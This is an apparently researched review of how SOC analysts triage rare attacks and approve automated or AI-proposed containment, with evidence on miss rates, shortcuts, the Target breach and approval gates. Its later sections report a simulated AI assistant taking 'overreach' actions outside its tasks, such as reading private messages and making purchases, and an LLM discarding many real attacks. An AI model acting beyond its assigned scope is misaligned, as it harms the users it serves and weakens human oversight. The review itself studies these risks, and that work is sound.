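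Roden and Layman gave participants no feedback, which may help explain why they found no clear effect. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. Repeatedly being told that there was nothing to find presumably teaches people to expect nothing. Without feedback, people may start to doubt themselves and report more. One participant in Roden and Layman's 86% group recalled escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

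Senior colleagues often tell working analysts when an escalation was unnecessary, but analysts who dismiss a real attack may never find out. This would probably make them set a stricter threshold for escalating, although none of these experiments tested this kind of uneven feedback. Radiologists, who also get only partial feedback, missed far more cancers at the low base rate in the clinic.

### Learning from too few attacks

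Rarity can also prevent people from learning what an attack looks like. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, trained 38 people on simulated network events, in ten rounds of 25 events shown four seconds apart. Threats made up 12% of the events for 20 participants and 52% for the other 18. An event was a threat if a user outside the company had caused it and the detection system had raised an alert, but participants had to discover this rule. After each round they learned how many hits and errors they had made, but not which events these were.

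Everyone then took the same test, in which eight of 25 events (32%) were threats. People trained with frequent threats caught 81% of the threats in the test, compared with 37% for people trained with rare threats. The frequent-threat group wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless events and the rare-threat group 4%, a difference that was not significant. The original results don't support Roden and Layman's summary, which says that training with frequent threats led to fewer false alarms.

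The participants' written explanations suggest a reason for the gap. Those trained with frequent threats paid attention to the two clues that mattered, the outside user and the alert. Those trained with rare threats often looked for the word "malicious" in the description, which was an unreliable sign, and alerts were not among their five most common clues. The rare-threat group had seen only 30 threats during training and the other group 130, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a low base rate from the effect of seeing few examples. On the job, though, the two occur together. A junior analyst who learns mainly from a live queue may see very few real attacks in the first year.

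Dutt and colleagues also used a mathematical model of their participants to predict what would happen if only 4% of the test events were threats. People trained with frequent threats would still catch more threats (76% against 46%) but would wrongly flag 16% of harmless events instead of 4%. Nobody tested this prediction on people. If it is right, a SOC that trains its analysts on frequent attacks would catch more attacks but have to investigate many more harmless alerts.

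### Rarity and fatigue

All of this evidence concerns rarity or the mix of alarms rather than alert fatigue, which takes longer to develop. Participants in Roden and Layman's experiment judged alarms for 8 to 31 minutes, and Sawyer and Hancock's sessions lasted about an hour. Roden and Layman observed that people decided faster as the task went on, but couldn't tell whether this came from learning or fatigue. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire.

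The groups also judged the same number of alarms, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a longer queue. The results suggest that raising the share of false alarms from 50% to 86% doesn't greatly increase misses among people who are fresh and have no time limit. The evidence that people miss more when targets are very rare is much stronger and includes studies of professionals at work, although most of it comes from people searching images rather than reading alerts.

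An analyst in a SOC has both problems at once. Months of false alarms might add to the effect of rarity, though experience might offset some of it. Only two of the people Roden recruited had a background in cybersecurity, and both were in the 50% group. By the thesis's scoring, they caught 90% of the real alarms and the novices caught 89%. Their precision was 0.77, slightly above their group's average of 0.75. Two people are too few to show the effect of experience, and working analysts also know their own network, which no volunteer could in a one-hour session.

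## How do working analysts decide, and what shortcuts do they take?

Working analysts know their own network, which should help them judge its alerts. In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe, using real alerts from the network they protect. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases, which together covered 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. They decided whether each case was a true or false alarm and explained why in their own words. They had their usual tools and access rights but could not use AI or talk to one another. The alerts were several weeks old so that nobody would remember them.

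| Case | Label in the study | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal security scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Computer trying to reach an attacker's control server | Real attack | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks, 31,518 events | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi device resending data | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
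| Malicious script on a computer | Real attack | 10 | 4 |

The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%, compared with the 67% they would have scored by calling every case a false alarm. On the two real attacks, 19 of 24 decisions were correct, four were wrong, and one analyst left an answer blank. The miss rate was 17% of the answers given, close to the typical volunteer's rate in the login experiment. With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 37%.

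One of the labels is also doubtful. Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call them a true alarm and write that the machine should never have produced this traffic. If the footnote is right, only three analysts judged that case correctly, including the one who gave the most valid explanations overall. The number of correct judgments would fall to 54 of 72, and the analysts would have caught 22 of 36 real problems, or 61%.

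### Right answers with poor reasons

Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation (the case-by-case results add up to 23). Another 35 came with a wrong or vague explanation, and three came with none. The answers show several shortcuts.

Some analysts gave the alert itself as their justification. For the computer that tried to reach a control server, they wrote the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted in the SIEM's output. For the malicious script, some wrote that the endpoint software had recognized it as malicious. That is true of every alert the endpoint software raises, including the false ones.

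Another shortcut was to treat "blocked" as "safe". One explanation read "action was prevented, it is OK". Security software had stopped both real attacks in the exercise. But if a firewall blocks a connection to an attacker's server, something on the computer tried to make that connection, and it may still be there and try another address.

One analyst finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but had not looked at the detailed fields, such as the network addresses and domains. Others said information was missing, such as what a machine was for, who owned an address or which ports were involved, but nearly all of this was in the logs or the SOC's database of its machines. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts had trouble finding and filtering the information under time pressure. Most of the analysts also said they had too little time.

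Participants with more confidence or experience did not give better explanations. One with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several usable explanations. But nobody in the group had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the study can't show whether long experience in that job improves explanations. Moosmann and colleagues attribute the best results to method. The three analysts they single out compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the machine database and looked for related activity. Two other analysts also classified all six cases correctly, so the evidence that method made the difference is suggestive at best.

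A poor explanation doesn't prove poor reasoning, either. These analysts may have had little practice in writing down their reasons. The only valid explanation of the developers' traffic was "developer test", which one of the three reviewers at first rejected as too vague. Weak explanations didn't predict missed attacks in this small group. Two of the three analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues rank lowest caught both attacks, while the analyst with the second-highest number of valid explanations missed the malicious script.

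### What junior analysts check

For *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud as they worked, because written answers reveal little about how someone reached a decision. All five were interns with about three months' experience at the commercial SOC in Eindhoven. Each investigated 80 of the 200 alerts, and two analysts saw each alert, for a total of 400 investigations. Real attacks are rare there, so the researchers replayed recorded traffic from ten malware attacks, which set off 22 of the alerts. The other 178 came from harmless activity or failed attacks, which this SOC dismisses.

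The researchers then noted which kinds of information each analyst used. They also built a support tool and tested it about a year later with four new interns, who investigated 18 of the same alerts. The table shows the share of investigations in which analysts considered each kind of information.

| | Attack alerts, no tool | Attack alerts, with tool | Other alerts, no tool | Other alerts, with tool |
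|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 44 | 20 | 356 | 16 |
| Is the alert relevant here? | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Are there related or earlier alerts? | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| What was the affected machine doing? | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Is there evidence about the attack or attacker? | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |
| Actions per investigation, median | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

Without the tool, analysts nearly always looked at the affected machine's traffic, but they did not consider related alerts in about half of the investigations. They often relied on memory instead of searching. For example, one remarked that password-guessing attacks happen "quite often", but in 400 investigations analysts checked an alert's past frequency only once. Still, they took twice as many steps on attack alerts as on the others, so they weren't applying the same quick routine to every alert.

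The order of steps varied widely between analysts and between types of alert. Two analysts often started with the detection rule and worked toward evidence of an attack. Another opened the wrong log in one investigation, then went back and forth eight times between finding logs and checking whether an address was malicious.

The 2025 study didn't report whether the analysts' decisions were correct, so it can't show whether skipping checks did any harm. An earlier experiment at the same SOC suggests that skipping checks does cause harm. In 2023, Kersten and colleagues gave ten junior analysts a set of 200 alerts with the same mix of categories. Five analysts followed a fixed process that covered all four questions in the table, and five worked as usual. The analysts who worked as usual wrongly dismissed attack alerts in 15 of 44 decisions (34%), compared with 5 of 44 (11%) for those who followed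 the process. On the other alerts that a senior analyst had graded, both groups were right about 95% of the time.

The analysts without the process typically dismissed an alert after a single step. Their individual miss rates ranged from one in nine to five in eight. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. They gave the process and extra training to the first five recruits and neither to the next five, so some of the improvement may come from the training or from differences between the people.

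### What the support tool changed

The tool from the 2025 study adds a panel to the SIEM with a tab for each of the four questions. It fills in some facts automatically, runs searches at a click, such as one for the alert's history, and lets analysts tick off what they have checked. Analysts can work in any order.

Analysts with the tool checked the relevance of every alert and looked for related alerts much more often than analysts without it. They needed fewer steps on attack alerts, a median of 5.5 instead of 8, but no fewer on the other alerts. Some analysts kept investigating after they had found enough to dismiss the alert. One found that no connection had succeeded, then took several more steps to try to find out whether the outside address was malicious before dismissing the alert.

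Kersten, Beelen and colleagues write that the tool makes analysts faster on attack alerts without lowering the quality of their work, but they measured speed by counting spoken actions rather than minutes, and quality by the range of information collected. The 2023 results make it plausible that the tool would reduce misses, but nobody has tested that. More than half of the alerts in the tool's trial came from attacks, so it can't show whether analysts would keep ticking the boxes through weeks of harmless alerts.

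### Shortcuts that a whole team takes

A SOC also decides which alerts its analysts will see. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules in nine organizations. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it produces, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One of them worked in incident response and so had to deal with the consequences of a miss.

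One security company tests new detection rules on the networks of several of its biggest customers. If a rule produces no alerts there, the staff assume it is well written and put it into use. The test shows that the rule won't flood the SOC, but not that it would detect the attack it was written for, which probably didn't occur during the trial. A rule that can never match anything because of a typo would also pass.

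When a rule produces too many alerts, some teams switch it off. One analyst said they would do so if a rule "doesn't let us sleep at night". This is often the only option for rules bought from a vendor, because the vendor's next update overwrites any changes. Switching off a rule can be reasonable, since a flood of alerts may overload the database and leave the SOC unable to see anything. Some interviewees tolerated noisy rules for severe threats, and one would accept a false positive rate of 50%. Teams notice a noisy rule within hours, but Vermeer and colleagues found that SOCs get barely any feedback about missed attacks, so a team may never learn that a rule it switched off would have caught an intruder.

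Suppression is a narrower measure that hides some of a rule's alerts but leaves the rule on. Security Onion's *Managing Alerts*, a guide to the software the Eindhoven SOC relies on, explains how to suppress a rule's alerts for particular addresses. *Reduce noise and false positives*, from the software company Elastic, describes several methods. An exception permanently hides alerts with certain values, such as the address of an organization's own scanner. Snoozing only pauses notifications, so analysts can still find the alerts later. Timed suppression shows the first alert about a machine and hides repeats for a set period. If an analyst wrongly dismisses that first alert, no further alerts from the rule will prompt a second look at the machine until the period ends.

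More precise rules would reduce the need for suppression. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied the rules of a commercial SOC and identified six design principles, which were refined with experienced rule designers. But a rule that closely fits one version of an attack may not detect the next.

There is less evidence about closing alerts in bulk, where an analyst dismisses a whole group with one decision. Moosmann and colleagues built this into their exercise by asking for one verdict per case, so a single answer about the internal scanner settled 15 alerts. The Eindhoven SOC instead has its junior analysts judge each alert separately, which takes longer and can hide connections between alerts. In the 400 investigations, an analyst only once mentioned recognizing an alert as part of an attack they had already investigated.

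Separate decisions give the SOC more chances to notice an attack. Suppose an attack sets off three alerts and an analyst has a 34% chance of dismissing each one. If the decisions were independent, the analyst would dismiss all three only about 4% of the time (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). If the analyst closes the three as a group, the chance of missing the attack stays at 34%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because an analyst who wrongly believes a certain kind of alert is harmless will probably make the same mistake three times.

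### Target, 2013

The standard example of ignored alerts is the theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. This account comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that draws mainly on press coverage and published expert analyses. The attackers got into the network on November 12, 2013, and had infected most of the store payment terminals by November 30. That day they also installed software to move the stolen data out, and they updated it twice around midnight on December 2. Each installation set off an urgent alert from FireEye, a malware detection system. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The data began leaving the network on December 2, and Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department ten days later.

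A Target security team in Bangalore received the alerts on November 30 and notified the main team in Minneapolis. According to *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014), the company said its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". The staff report instead describes a failure to react. In both accounts, a warning reached people who could have acted on it about two days before any data left.

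Researchers often blame alert fatigue for the Target breach. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) write in *CORTEX*, a paper about AI agents for triage, that the breach illustrates the risk of "drowning in noise". Fatigue may be part of the explanation. FireEye had given the threat only the generic name "malware.binary" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*), and a team that had seen many such alerts turn out to be harmless might well have stopped taking them seriously. But showing this would require evidence that the team had become less careful after a long run of harmless alerts. Target has acknowledged that its staff evaluated the alert and misjudged it, which could also have resulted from the vague label, a poor handover between two cities or a mistaken view of the server's importance.

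The breach also had causes unrelated to the analysts. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) cites two people who audited the performance of FireEye's system after the breach and said Target's security team had turned off its option to delete malware automatically. The attackers had entered with a supplier's stolen password, and Target had apparently not separated its payment systems well enough from the rest of its network. Automatic deletion might have stopped this malware, but the attackers would still have been inside the network. The breach is therefore good evidence that people can see an urgent alert and misjudge it, but weak evidence about how often fatigue is the cause.

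### When pattern recognition fails

Many of these shortcuts may be skill. People who are good at a job often recognize a familiar situation without being able to say how, and the analysts' decisions were mostly right. Moosmann and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kersten's group in which four analysts judged ten alerts each and got 36 of the 40 right.

Analysts can sometimes settle an alert with a single check. In 24 of the Eindhoven investigations, they dismissed an alert because the outside server had returned a "404" error, meaning the requested page didn't exist. The computer hadn't received the suspected malware, so it hardly mattered whether the server was malicious.

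A shortcut can fail when an analyst applies it to the wrong kind of alert. In the 2023 experiment, one analyst dismissed a connection to an attacker's control server because it contained only ten packets (the small units in which networks send data), below the analyst's cutoff of 50. The researchers later learned that people at the SOC used this cutoff for password-guessing attacks, which involve far more traffic than an infected computer needs to contact its controller.

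Some shortcuts depend only on how rare attacks are. Two analysts dismissed an alert about the Dridex malware family because it came from a JA3 rule, which identifies programs by how they set up encrypted connections. Harmless programs often match these rules, so the analysts expected a false positive. An analyst who followed the structured process also expected one, commenting, "JA3 is never interesting for us," but found other evidence and escalated the alert. An analyst who dismissed every JA3 alert would nearly always be right but would miss every attack that only a JA3 rule detects.

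Analysts can also reach the right decision through faulty reasoning. In Moosmann and colleagues' exercise, one analyst correctly called the developers' traffic a false alarm, giving the reason "download Ubuntu", a common operating system. Analysts in that SOC are supposed to treat such downloads as real alarms because they can conceal malicious activity. This traffic was harmless only because a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Without that rule, the same reasoning would lead the analyst to dismiss an alert that needed investigation.

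Attackers can exploit what analysts consider normal. In the Target breach, they disguised the software that moved the stolen data as a product from BMC Software, whose management tools Target apparently used. They also sent data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with traffic during the busiest shopping hours.

Experience may not correct these habits, because analysts often never learn that they dismissed a real attack. An analyst who believes that JA3 alerts are never interesting will therefore see each attack they dismiss as more evidence for that belief.

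## What is known about people approving automated containment?

No published study appears to report how often SOC staff approve a containment action they should have refused. There also seem to be no published figures from working SOAR platforms on how many proposals people approve, how long they take to decide, how many requests expire or how often someone later reverses an approved action. Any estimate of wrongful approvals at a military gate therefore has to start from related evidence, such as miss rates in triage, rather than a measured SOC rate.

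Some companies probably have data on how often people approve containment actions by mistake. Microsoft, for example, tracks all pending and completed actions in Defender's Action Center, so it could in principle count the approved actions that customers later undid. That count would be lower than the true number of mistakes, because customers only undo the ones they notice.

The hands-on study by Bridges and colleagues tested how people work with SOAR tools, not whether they approve the right actions. Participants did slightly worse with the tools they preferred, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an approval step works.

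### Evidence about delay

The closest thing to field data on the effect of waiting for approval comes from Microsoft. Defender for Endpoint, its product for protecting individual computers, originally held every proposed fix for approval by default. Microsoft first changed the default for new customers, then in early 2021 switched customers who had signed up for preview features to full automation. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (2021), a post by israelcohen on the company's blog, reports that Microsoft had seen thousands of cases in which fully automated organizations contained threats while others remained at high risk because actions were awaiting approval. Over a year, customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers with less automation.

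If both groups had faced the same amount of malware, the group without full automation would have left in place about 29% of what full automation removed (40 of every 140 samples). But the groups may have differed in size or in how often they were attacked, and Microsoft had an interest in defending its new default. The figure also counts only files that Microsoft was confident were malicious, so it suggests that approval delays many correct actions but can't show how many harmful actions the approvers stopped.

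Microsoft may be removing that approval step from the product. Microsoft (2026) scheduled separate automated investigations on endpoints to end in September 2026, including for US Defense Department customers, and moved detection and response into its always-on antivirus software. The notice doesn't cover what happens to settings that required approval.

Mohsin and colleagues tested an AI assistant called CyberAlly in wargames. Restarting a service still needed a person's approval, but the assistant got more freedom as analysts came to trust it, and response times fell by more than 60%. The faster responses don't show whether the analysts were right to trust the assistant.

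Such trust can be misplaced. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's network and let a language model close alerts by itself. The model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but it also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks. It did much better when fixed rules limited in advance what it could close. It then discarded none of the 25 attacks left for it to decide in three simulated networks, but four in three others.

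### A router that blocks without asking

The best public record of containment without human approval comes from the supercomputing center in Illinois. Since 2020, its "black hole router", together with firewall rules, has blocked addresses that set off certain alerts. The SOC set it to act only on patterns that strongly indicate an attack. According to Yang and colleagues, it handled 6.47 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, or 44.9% of the total. About 97% of the attack attempts it blocked were scans, in which an outsider probes many machines for a way in.

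Even with these conservative rules, many of the alerts came from legitimate activity. Of the 6.47 million alerts that the router handled, Yang and colleagues attribute 3.95 million to attack attempts and the rest, about 39%, to benign triggers such as scans by outside security companies.

That isn't a rate of wrongful containment. One blocked scanner can set off thousands of alerts, and blocking a hired tester for a while may do little harm. Yang and colleagues don't report how many legitimate users lost access or how often staff lifted a block, and both would be needed to work out the rate. The effect on workload is also uncertain, because the center improved its alert rules at around the same time.

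Outside addresses are among the easier things to block automatically. Blocking them usually leaves the center's own machines running, although some of the addresses could belong to researchers working abroad. Isolating an internal server would be riskier to automate.

### Which actions wait for a person?

Designers have long stopped automation at around the point of containment. Islam (2020), in *A Multi-Vocal Review of Security Orchestration*, found that software can safely send notifications, assign incidents and add background information, but that containing a breach often requires a person. Customers also seem to want a person involved. Prophet Security's *Top SOAR Playbook Use Cases* describes teams that wanted containment ready to run as soon as someone approved it, but almost never wanted it to run automatically. Some had a separate approval process for important people's machines.

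*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) rated the autonomy of published AI agent systems from 0, for those that only make recommendations, to 3, for the most autonomous. Most defensive systems were at levels 0 to 2 because they needed human approval and had limited authority, while most offensive systems were at level 3 and largely ran without approval.

Three designs from 2026, including *AgentSOC*, sort actions by risk so that people review only some of them. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) combines a trained decision policy with a language model that writes explanations for the analyst. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system for schools and universities in which fixed rules choose the response and a small language model only gives advice, described in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*.

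| Design | Runs without approval | Waits for a person | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSOC* | Playbooks with low estimated impact | Playbooks with high estimated impact | Practice runs on an artificial network of 50 nodes |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Information gathering, and reversible containment that an AI "critic" has checked | Actions classed as irreversible, such as disconnecting a computer | Detection accuracy on recorded logins, and software speed |
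| Huynh and colleagues | Responses to high-risk alerts, if policy and safety checks allow | Responses to medium-risk alerts | 96 software tests and 30 timing runs on simulated alerts |

None of the three tested a human reviewer. Huynh and colleagues found that their software handled approvals and refusals correctly in all ten tests, but they had no administrators try it and didn't measure how often it responded wrongly.

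The designs also use "risk" in conflicting ways. In AgentSOC, it mainly means the harm the response could do to the business, so the most disruptive playbooks wait for approval. Huynh and colleagues use it to mean the danger of the attack, so the response to the most serious alerts may run immediately. If a severe attack reached a university's main login server, AgentSOC would probably require approval before isolating the server, while the other system might block the attacking address immediately. Either choice can be sensible, but a policy that requires approval for "high-risk actions" without defining risk could produce opposite results in the two systems.

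AgentSOC scores each action as 0.7 times its estimated containment value minus 0.3 times its estimated business impact. In the paper's example, isolating a finance workstation gets 0.92 for containment and 0.15 for impact, which gives a score of 0.599. Disabling the user's account scores 0.498. Isolation would still rank first if its true impact were three times the estimate. The impact estimates come from simple rules of thumb, and a wrong one could let a disruptive playbook run without an analyst reviewing it.

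Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe their gate inconsistently. In one passage, reversible containment runs by itself once the critic has checked it, but in another, the system can't make any change to the infrastructure until a person clicks to approve. They also class disconnecting a computer as irreversible, though Microsoft's product lets an analyst undo it with a button. These details determine what the reviewer sees, so an organization would need to settle them before measuring anything.

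They also report that the full cycle from detection to human approval takes a median of 6.3 seconds. But the steps they timed end when the language model finishes writing its explanation, which alone takes 3.8 seconds. The total leaves out the time a person needs to read the explanation, check it and decide. If that took two minutes, the cycle would be about 20 times as long.

### What a slow approval costs

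An attacker can keep working while a proposal waits. Microsoft analyzed dozens of ransomware cases and found that once an attacker starts deploying the ransomware, an analyst has less than 20 minutes to limit the attack effectively. That analysis is a few years old. A more recent Microsoft blog post, *Disrupt AWS attacks automatically in Microsoft Sentinel* (eyalh, 2026), describes attacks as spreading "in minutes" but gives no exact figure. Microsoft sells automatic containment, so it has a reason to stress speed.

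If 20 minutes is roughly right, a five-minute approval deadline uses up a quarter of the available time. A seven-day deadline is about 500 times too long to help with ransomware and is useful mainly for cleaning up afterwards.

The software may also delay a request before a person sees it. When Huynh and colleagues sent their system eight medium-risk alerts together, it took just over five minutes to process them all because the language model could handle only one at a time. One alert waited almost two minutes in the queue. An attack that sets off many alerts at once could therefore delay the most important requests.

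In the November 2021 break-in at the Illinois center, the attacker had about three and a half hours. The attacker scanned at least 35 other machines inside the network, and the router blocked those scans automatically. No automatic control stopped the captured database server from attacking outsiders. It made 1,069 attempts to log in to outside websites and opened 5,164 connections to guess passwords before an analyst cut it off.

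No proposal was waiting for approval that night, so most of the delay may have been the time it took someone to notice. But an approval step that depends on the same night staff could have similar delays. The SOC later added a router rule to block this kind of login attempt.

### What a wrong containment costs

In April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that mistook svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, for a virus. Computers running a common version of Windows XP quarantined the file, and many then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. A quarantined file is normally easy to restore, but staff often had to repair these computers one at a time because those that were offline couldn't receive a fix over the network.

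Requiring human approval might have limited the damage if an approver had recognized the file after the first few requests. That is far from certain, because attackers often name their malware after this file, and an approver in a hurry could easily have taken the name for a disguise and approved the quarantine. Trying the update on a few machines first would have been more dependable, because the failure was obvious immediately.

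Attackers can also cause wrong containment on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use Microsoft's automatic containment to disable all of an organization's user accounts. Someone approving each action would probably become suspicious well before every account was disabled. Software that evaluates each account separately may disable them all unless its designers have limited how many it can disable in total.

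Side effects can also be hard to detect. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a practice network and found that their actions could have unintended effects. Some actions turned machines off, which made it hard to confirm that the actions had worked.

Time limits reduce the harm from a mistaken isolation. According to Devicebase's *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026), the automatic isolation that Microsoft began testing in May 2026 ends after a set period, and staff can release a device earlier. But a correct isolation may also end before anyone has removed the attacker.

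### Approving the playbook instead of each action

Many organizations respond to these delays by approving a playbook once and letting it run whenever its conditions are met. Splunk's *Automate containment and response actions* gives the usual reasons: responses take seconds, the team can manage with fewer analysts, and those analysts have more time for unusual cases.

Microsoft has made this change available for email, where approval of each action is still the default. Since May 2025, administrators have been able to choose groups of malicious messages that the software removes without further approval, as KellyCrider announced in *Auto-Remediation of Malicious Messages in Automated Investigation and Response (AIR) is GA*. Administrators make this choice before any of the messages exist.

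In the first section's invented example, the reviewer at the gate checked 200 proposed actions, stopping six of the 10 harmful ones but also refusing 19 correct ones. If the organization approves the playbook instead, all 200 actions run, so six more harmful actions and 19 more correct ones go through. Keeping the individual gate is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than about three times as much damage as blocking a correct one (19 / 6 ≈ 3.2). The real threshold would be higher, because the gate also takes up staff time and delays the correct actions that the reviewer approves.

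Someone reviewing a playbook isn't racing an attacker and can test the playbook on past cases. If five of the 10 harmful actions involved payment servers, one exception for those servers would prevent all five. Microsoft does similar testing for its automatic containment, running new detectors in a trial mode before releasing them widely.

When people approve a playbook in advance, no one checks the individual case. The reviewer can't know that a particular laptop will be running a hospital's scheduling system next Tuesday, or that an odd sign-in will come from an employee on a business trip. A mistake in the playbook also repeats every time the playbook runs, whereas a mistake about one proposal affects only that proposal.

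This makes it important for the reviewer to understand the playbook, but research suggests that may be difficult. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) summarizes studies by Schlette, Stevens and their colleagues that found significant gaps in how playbooks are designed and how usable they are in practice. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that playbooks often run to more than 40 pages, much of it general advice with no direct bearing on the response. The paper promotes two- to three-page plans written by AI, which gives the researchers a reason to emphasize the contrast.

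Clearer playbooks wouldn't remove the need for judgment. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, found that playbooks can help make up for inexperience. It also describes a conflict between having analysts respond consistently and having them think creatively. Fully automated playbooks prioritize consistency, even when an experienced analyst would have deviated from the playbook.

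An approved playbook can also go out of date without anyone editing it, because its steps rely on commands to other companies' products, and those companies change the commands. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *CCR*, cite a study of 2,224 descriptions of the interfaces that accept such commands. It found 251 versions with changes that could break existing connections, and in 87% of those, the developers hadn't first marked the old command as outdated. Zych and colleagues are building a shared library of tested connections for CACAO playbooks, but each organization that uses it still has to set up its own approval process. Unless that process includes regular retesting, the organization may not discover that a containment step has stopped working until an attack.

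## Does a proposal from an AI system weaken the human check?

Some SOC staff who use language models now worry that they will miss attacks by trusting the software too much. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organizations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defenses by attacking them. All had used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Asked to rate five risks of using LLMs in a SOC, participants in almost every interview rated over-reliance highest. One security chief described the change: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Few of the rule writers Vermeer and colleagues interviewed had shared that concern.

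The practitioners mostly blamed people rather than the models. They mentioned time pressure, exhaustion and inexperience, and thought analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with software. A few admitted they don't always check an LLM's output. One SOC manager expected the checking to fade gradually. Because the tool works well, people would skip one review because it is easier, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing the change.

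These are perceptions, since nobody counted the attacks that analysts missed while using an LLM, and the manager was predicting a problem, not reporting one. The researchers themselves had also put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. Thurner and colleagues suggest an experiment that would measure miss rates by having junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM.

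Most of the practitioners wanted LLMs to err on the side of false positives and leave the final check to a person. But more false positives would make real attacks a smaller share of what the reviewer sees, so the prevalence effect could lead the reviewer to miss more of them.

### Approving actions outside the task

The closest measurement of approval itself comes from outside SOCs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analyzed how 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated AI assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions in one scripted day. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

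Participants worked under one of three arrangements. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, the automatic condition, a language model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and passing ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreach actions, so participants still decided whether to approve each of these. In the third, participants first wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The assistant followed these rules, asking for approval only where the rule was "ask". Five harmless-looking actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

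| | Asked each time | Automatic review | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person, mean | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| All overreach carried out | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

People who had to approve every action let through 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the overreaching ones, a sensitivity of about 60%, so they weren't simply clicking "yes". The difference between 40% and 46% could easily be chance in groups this small.

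An action can overreach without doing harm, though. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and 88% of the first group approved it. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Without the airport call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. The rates therefore measure how often people approved actions nobody had asked for, and only some of those approvals would count as wrongful at a military or SOC gate.

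### Why 67% is not a causal effect

Yan warns against reading the 67% approval rate as evidence that writing a policy makes people careless. Participants in the policy group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. Someone who chose "never" for private information didn't get the request to read bank transactions, and would probably have refused it. The remaining requests went to people more open to such actions, so the approval rate could rise even if writing a policy changed nobody's mind.

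This selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the policy group had been asked about all 245 overreach actions and had approved 40% of them, as the first group did, it would have approved about 99. The rules settled 46 of the 245 without asking anyone. Even if participants would have refused all 46, they would have approved 99 of the other 199, or 50%, which is still well below 67%.

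The last row of the table avoids the problem because it counts every overreach action, including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically. By that measure, the policy group still did 20 percentage points worse than the group that approved everything, after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32). Yan recruited some of the policy group later, without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among participants in the original random assignment.

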